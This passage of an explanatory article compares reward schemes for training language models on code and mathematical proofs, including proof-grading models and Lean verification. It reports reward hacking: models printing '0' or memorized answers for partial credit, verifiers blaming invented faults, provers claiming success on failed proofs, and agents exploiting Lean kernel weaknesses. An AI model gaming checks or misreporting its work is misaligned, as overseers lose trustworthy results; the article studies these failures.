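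They trained it on 742 puzzles in three ways:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Full marks for passing every test, otherwise nothing | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Early progress, then a plateau after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of programs fully right |
| Share of tests passed, then full marks only | Under 1% fully right for about 450 steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

Training on partial credit alone stalled, much as the Princeton analysis would predict, but it first brought the model close enough for full solutions to appear occasionally. The all-or-nothing reward could then build on these solutions, and it needs very few of them. Each step used 768 programs, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would produce a full solution about every 13 steps.

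This result is also evidence against the view of Yue and colleagues that training on answers merely makes solutions the model can already produce more likely. But the puzzles are artificial and closely related, so one discovery can solve the whole family. Sun and colleagues saw the same sudden rise with other models and other kinds of problems.

### Unit tests in programming

Programming lends itself to partial credit because a program can pass some tests and fail others. The developers of DeepCoder, an open programming model with 14 billion parameters, chose not to use it. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, they feared that the model would print memorized answers to public tests or settle for passing easy edge cases. *Open, Compact Code Generator* reports that they instead rewarded a program only if it passed all of the 15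 hardest tests within a time limit of 6 to 12 seconds. The developers, Luo, Tan and colleagues, report that training raised the model's score on the LiveCodeBench programming problems from 53.0% to 60.6%.

A separate experiment supports their concern about easy marks. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write in Lua, a less common programming language. When rewarded only for passing every test, it solved 24.8% of a set of competition problems. When programs that ran without errors but gave wrong output also earned a reward of 0.2, two runs reached only 13.3% and 15.6%. These models often announced a "draft" answer and wrote a program that only printed something like "0".

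The grader awarded those marks correctly, since the programs did run. But a real attempt at a solution can crash, which a program that just prints "0" avoids. If half of a model's real attempts crash, the attempts score higher on average than printing "0" only when more than 12.5% of them are fully correct. On LiveCodeBench the loss was smaller, from 23.0% to 18.6% and 20.2%. Two other all-or-nothing runs with the same settings scored 19.9% and 21.6%, so part of that drop could be due to chance.

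Rewarding a program for the share of tests it passes is more sensible than rewarding any program that runs, but it brought no lasting benefit in a controlled comparison. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three models on 3,521 problems with either this reward or an all-or-nothing one. They repeated the comparison for one model with RLOO, an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the share of 403 test problems solved in one attempt and at least once in sixteen attempts.

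| Model and algorithm | One attempt, all or nothing | One attempt, share of tests | Sixteen attempts, all or nothing | Sixteen attempts, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7 billion, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7 billion, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

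With GRPO, the first model improved faster early on with partial credit, but the all-or-nothing run caught up. With sixteen attempts, all-or-nothing rewards did better in all four comparisons. Each gap was only seven to nine problems, so the consistency across comparisons is more convincing than any single result.

A schedule like the one that worked for Manufactoria made almost no difference here. With partial credit for the first 256 of 768 steps, the first model solved 40.6% of the problems in one attempt and 57.8% in sixteen, nearly the same as with all-or-nothing rewards throughout. These models could already solve many of the problems, so they had less need for an initial stage of partial credit to help them reach full solutions.

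### Programs that pass tests for the wrong reasons

Li and colleagues suspected that passing more tests doesn't reliably mean a program is closer to correct. They tested this on 392 problems for which none of the model's sixteen programs passed every test. They made one small update to the model from the partial rewards and measured whether a known correct program became more likely. The change was close to zero on average.

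DeepSeek-R1 then compared the failed programs with the correct one and sorted them into those that needed only a small repair and those that took the wrong approach, such as programs that were too slow or written to fit the tests. One task was to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, keeping only the remainder after division by 12,345. A program that multiplied everything into one enormous number passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program used a better method but failed because of a small error.

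For 318 of the 392 problems, some programs were repairable and others were on the wrong track. In 36.5% of these 318, the best program on the wrong track passed more tests than the best repairable one. In 57.4% of all 392 problems, at least one program on the wrong track had a positive advantage while a repairable one had a negative advantage, though a single such pair among a problem's sixteen programs was enough to count. The judge compared every program with a single correct solution, so it may have classed some programs that used a different but valid method as being on the wrong track.

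Some researchers have tried to fix the partial reward instead of dropping it. *RefineRL* (2026) counts the tests a program passes before its first failure and squares the fraction, so passing the first five of ten tests earns 0.25 and passing the first nine earns 0.81. *Beyond Binary* (2026) corrects for large numbers of easy tests outweighing progress on hard ones, and combines this with a reward for complete programs. It reports gains of up to 8.83 percentage points over other methods, including all-or-nothing rewards. So even though rewarding the plain share of tests passed fails, better-designed partial credit may still work.

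Faulty tests are another reason to use partial credit. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a model rewarded for the share of tests it passed, where about 5.3% of the tests had wrong expected answers. If such errors were spread at random, a correct program would fail at least one of 15 tests on 56% of problems and receive no reward for them under an all-or-nothing rule. With partial credit, it would lose only about a twentieth of its reward on average.

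The same model did pick up some of the habits that DeepCoder's developers feared. Of 700 programs the researchers read, 56 contained memorized sample answers and 4 were constant or trivial guesses. But 59 of these 60 programs failed every hidden test, so they barely inflated the model's score.

### Conditions that favor each scheme

All-or-nothing rewards suit problems that a model already solves occasionally, especially if half-right solutions are far more common than full ones or partial credit gives easy points for work that doesn't lead to a solution. These rewards need reliable tests. Sampling more solutions per problem makes them usable on harder problems. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 96 solutions has a 62% chance of including at least one full solution, compared with 15% for a group of 16.

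Partial credit is the better choice when full solutions almost never appear or when many tests are faulty. It is also safer when progress on one part of a task makes the other parts easier. If partial credit is used only to reach the first full solutions, the Manufactoria result suggests switching to all-or-nothing rewards soon after they appear, even while they make up less than 1% of attempts.

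A training set usually contains both kinds of problems, so any single reward scheme will be wrong for some of them. Shang and colleagues suggest choosing the reward for each problem and changing it as training proceeds, but they leave the design of such a scheme to future work.

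## Marking whole proofs

A grader can run tests on a program or compare an equation's solution with a key, but it has to read the argument to mark a proof. The problem already states the conclusion, so every attempt to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational ends with the same sentence.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, had experts do this for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest of six proof problems for the country's best school mathematicians. They tested the first models within hours of the problems' release in March 2025, too early for solutions to have entered the training data. Four former olympiad contestants wrote a 7-point scheme for each problem, and two of them marked each solution.

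One problem was to prove that, for every large enough odd number n, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d. A solution earned 1 point for a formula that gives each digit, 3 for rewriting the formula in a form that is easy to bound, 2 for the bound and 1 for choosing a large enough starting value. The table gives total marks out of 42, averaged over four attempts, for seven of the eleven models. The last two columns show the marks two language models gave the same solutions, using the experts' scheme and a correct solution.

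| Model | Experts | o4-mini as marker | o3-mini as marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 15.1 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

Only one of the seven weakest models' 168 attempts earned full marks. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem. The models almost always wrote that they had succeeded, although o3 twice wrote that it had no rigorous proof.

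### Habits from answer-based training

Petrov and colleagues trace two of the models' habits to training on final answers. Models often put a final answer in a box, even when the problem asked only for a proof. On a problem whose answer was "all even numbers", QwQ found that every even number qualified, but then reasoned its way to boxing only the number 2. Models also checked a few small cases and claimed that the pattern always held. This can be enough when only the final answer is graded, but it doesn't prove that the pattern holds.

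The explanation is plausible, but the researchers compared finished models from several companies, so they couldn't separate the effect of the reward from other differences in training.

According to Enterprise DNA, a jury of three language models gave GPT-5.4 95.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47% on the 2026 USAMO. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored 35 out of 42 in 2025. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored all 42 points a year later.

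### Training a model to mark proofs

Petrov and colleagues had wondered whether GRPO was adequate for highly precise work. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeekMath-V2* how DeepSeek-AI kept GRPO but changed the reward. The company trained a model to mark proofs, then used its marks to train a model that writes them.

The verifier's training data came from 17,503 contest problems, for which an earlier model wrote candidate proofs. Experts marked a sample of these proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap got 0. The verifier then learned to write a criticism of each proof, followed by a score, without a reference solution or criteria specific to the problem.

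verifier's reward = 1 − the gap between its score and the experts' score

A response in the wrong format received no reward. The verifier was trained on experts' scores, which reflected how good a proof was but not where it failed. This supervision is less detailed than in DeepMind's 2022 comparison on school arithmetic problems, where people marked the first wrong step.

That left a loophole. Suppose experts give a proof 0.5 because it skips a case. A verifier that also gives 0.5 earns the full reward of 1, even if it blames a division by zero that never occurs. Training a grader this way has the same weakness as training a solver by answer matching, because the score is in effect a short final answer with three possible values, and nobody checks the criticism behind it.

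Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second grader, which they call a meta-verifier. Experts rated some of the verifier's criticisms by whether the faults were real and justified the score. The meta-verifier learned from these ratings, and its own rating became part of the reward:

verifier's reward = closeness to the experts' score × quality of the criticism

The invented division by zero now earns 1 × 0 = 0. On proofs held back for testing, the average quality of the criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. Testing only the accuracy of the scores would have revealed neither this improvement nor the invented faults.

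However, the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and this measurement, so some of the rise could come from criticisms that the meta-verifier scores higher but that are no more accurate.

### Credit for admitting a flaw

The model that writes proofs, called the prover, also has to criticize each of its proofs and then score it.

prover's reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its self-criticism

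The verifier assigns the proof score. Accuracy is again 1 minus the gap between the two scores. In the table, the assumed quality is 1 for an honest self-criticism and 0 for one that hides a flaw.

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 + 0 = 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

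A response whose proof has a fatal error gets a reward of 0.24 if it assesses the proof honestly and 0 if it bluffs. GRPO can turn this small difference into a large advantage. If four proofs all fail and only one comes with an honest assessment, that response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each bluff gets −0.58. If the reward depended on the proof alone, all four would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from them.

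This credit doesn't discourage attempts the way credit for "I don't know" can. If a prover always judges its own proofs correctly, and they score 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is 0.24 + 0.76p, which rises as its proofs improve.

However, the reward favors admitting a flaw only if the verifier can find it. If the verifier misses a gap and gives the proof 1, a prover that also scores the proof 1 gets a reward of 1.00, while one that reports the gap and scores the proof 0.5 gets at most 0.76 + 0.12 = 0.88. The prover starts each round of training as a copy of the verifier, so both may miss the same gaps.

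Shao and colleagues tried to keep the verifier able to judge the prover's newest proofs by retraining it on them. For each proof, the verifier generated several independent criticisms, and the meta-verifier voted on whether the faults were real. If it confirmed enough of the harshest criticisms, their score became the proof's label. If it confirmed no criticisms at all, the proof was labeled correct. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human marking entirely. It can catch flaws that the verifier detects only occasionally, but it labels a flawed proof correct if the verifier never detects the flaw.

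### Contest results without a control

For the hardest contests, the model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and checked each proof 64 times. It then used the criticisms from those checks to rewrite the best proofs, until one passed all 64 checks or 16 rounds had gone by. If each check has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, and the checks are independent, at least one of the 64 will almost certainly catch it.

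Experts marked the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025, and four from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90.

These results show that a model can learn to write excellent proofs from another model's marks, but they don't show how much the marks contributed, because Shao and colleagues didn't train a copy of the same model on final answers alone. Their model did better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five fields of mathematics when they compared single attempts at 91 easier problems. But the three models differ in much more than their rewards, and DeepSeek-AI's own verifier marked the proofs. The experiment by Yuan and colleagues is better evidence of the reward's effect because it trained copies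 of one model with different rewards, although its problems all had final answers.

### How reliably models mark proofs

Early tests found that models graded proofs poorly. o3-mini gave its own USAMO solutions 19.5 marks where experts gave 0.9. It gave its highest total to QwQ, one of the weakest models, perhaps because QwQ's solutions were simpler and easier to follow. o4-mini was closer to the experts overall, but its marks averaged 8.5 above the experts' marks for the four OpenAI models and 2.8 above for the other seven. It may have favored related models, or it may have rewarded clear writing, since the experts found OpenAI's solutions unusually clear.

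In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 48 solutions to the same USAMO problems. They took correct solutions and added errors that should lose a known number of marks. Two experts then marked the altered solutions from 0 to 7, giving the same mark 58% of the time and marks within one point of each other 85% of the time.

The researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The two experts reached 0.76. Even with a reference solution and a mark scheme, the general models stayed below the 0.70 that some researchers consider acceptable for automated scoring in education. Without those aids, the best result was 0.53.

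This table gives results with both aids. The last column shows how far, on average, the marks in the middle column were above or below the experts' marks.

| Marker | Agreement, one verdict | Agreement, majority of 16 | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | 0.64 | −0.6 marks |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.45 | +1.4 marks |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 0.33 | 0.30 | +1.8 marks |
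| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | +2.2 marks |

Asking the same model 16 times helped little, because the researchers had set the models to give nearly the same response each time.

An overly generous grader narrows the gap between flawed and sound proofs, because a perfect proof can't get more than 7 marks and only flawed proofs can gain. The generosity would be harmless in training if it raised every mark equally, because GRPO ignores a constant added to all rewards.

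In a more elaborate method, the model wrote an argument for each possible mark from 0 to 7, then evaluated those arguments repeatedly, focusing on the marks that looked most promising. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its excess to 0.3 marks. The method needs a reference solution and a mark scheme, so it can't mark proofs of open problems.

The test is a limited guide to training because it uses one contest and its planted errors may be harder to spot than those models make naturally. DeepSeek-AI's verifier also works without a reference solution, but it had special training and needs to distinguish only three levels, so the figure of 0.53 doesn't measure its reliability.

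Special training helps. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, trained models to judge proofs as valid or invalid. On 238 human-labeled proofs, their 32-billion-parameter model was right 82.4% of the time, up from 72.5% before training. Calling every proof valid would have been right 59% of the time.

They rewarded only the verdict and had a problem similar to DeepSeek-AI's. With two possible verdicts, a random guess earns the reward half the time, so training sometimes reinforced criticism that repeated itself, broke off or reached a verdict without giving a reason. Once such text became visible, training often collapsed within 5 to 10 steps.

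Response length caused a further bias. Standard GRPO averages each response's update over its tokens, so a token in a 100-token acceptance gets ten times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token rejection with the same advantage. Early in training, the models tended to accept proofs too easily and their acceptances were short, so the averaging strengthened their tendency to accept.

The researchers fixed this by giving longer responses somewhat more weight. They also added a language model that cancels the reward for malformed criticism. That model checks the writing and not the mathematics, so a fluent criticism that invents a fault can still earn full reward.

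Even specialists find research mathematics hard to mark. Scientific American describes a project in which paid experts spent two days at Harvard marking AI-written proofs. One participant called the marking "a painful, thankless task". The experts accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, but some proofs were borderline.

### A program that checks every step

With a formal proof, no reader has to judge each step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the best-known system of this kind, a person writes the proof in a programming language, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects it.

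As a reward, this verdict is binary like answer matching, but it depends on all of the reasoning. Either of the two mistakes that cancel in the solution to 3(x − 2) = x + 6 would stop the kernel from accepting the proof. However, a proof with one small gap gets the same 0 as nonsense. Models have still done well with formal proofs. Shao and colleagues note that another system, Seed-Prover, used them to solve five of the six IMO 2025 problems, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2 solved.

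On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any referee could read. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that an independent checker accepted all of it in about 28 minutes. The following day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

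Proof checkers can have bugs. de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding weaknesses in Lean's kernel. If a model found one during training, the reward would reinforce exploiting it, as with any other loophole. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* not having seen an agent try this without being asked. The Riemann proof passed several independently written checkers, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is consistent.

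### What Lean leaves to people

Lean establishes that a proof is valid for the statement written in the file, but somebody still has to decide whether that is the intended statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog guide for mathematicians learning Lean, examines a collection of 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the guide reports that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. For one paper on Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, the code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that Lean accepted the code could easily have been misled.

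If a model writes its own Lean statement, it can earn the reward by proving something easier. A developer who uses Lean as a reward can prevent this by fixing the statement before training. Experts had already vetted a statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. People then had to judge only a short definition and could leave the 17 million lines to the programs.

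Lean also doesn't check whether people can understand a proof. It accepted both the original proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared five days later and is more than 200 times shorter. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) is writing a guide to the argument in ordinary mathematical language, with the help of AI models. Two days after the release, the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove.
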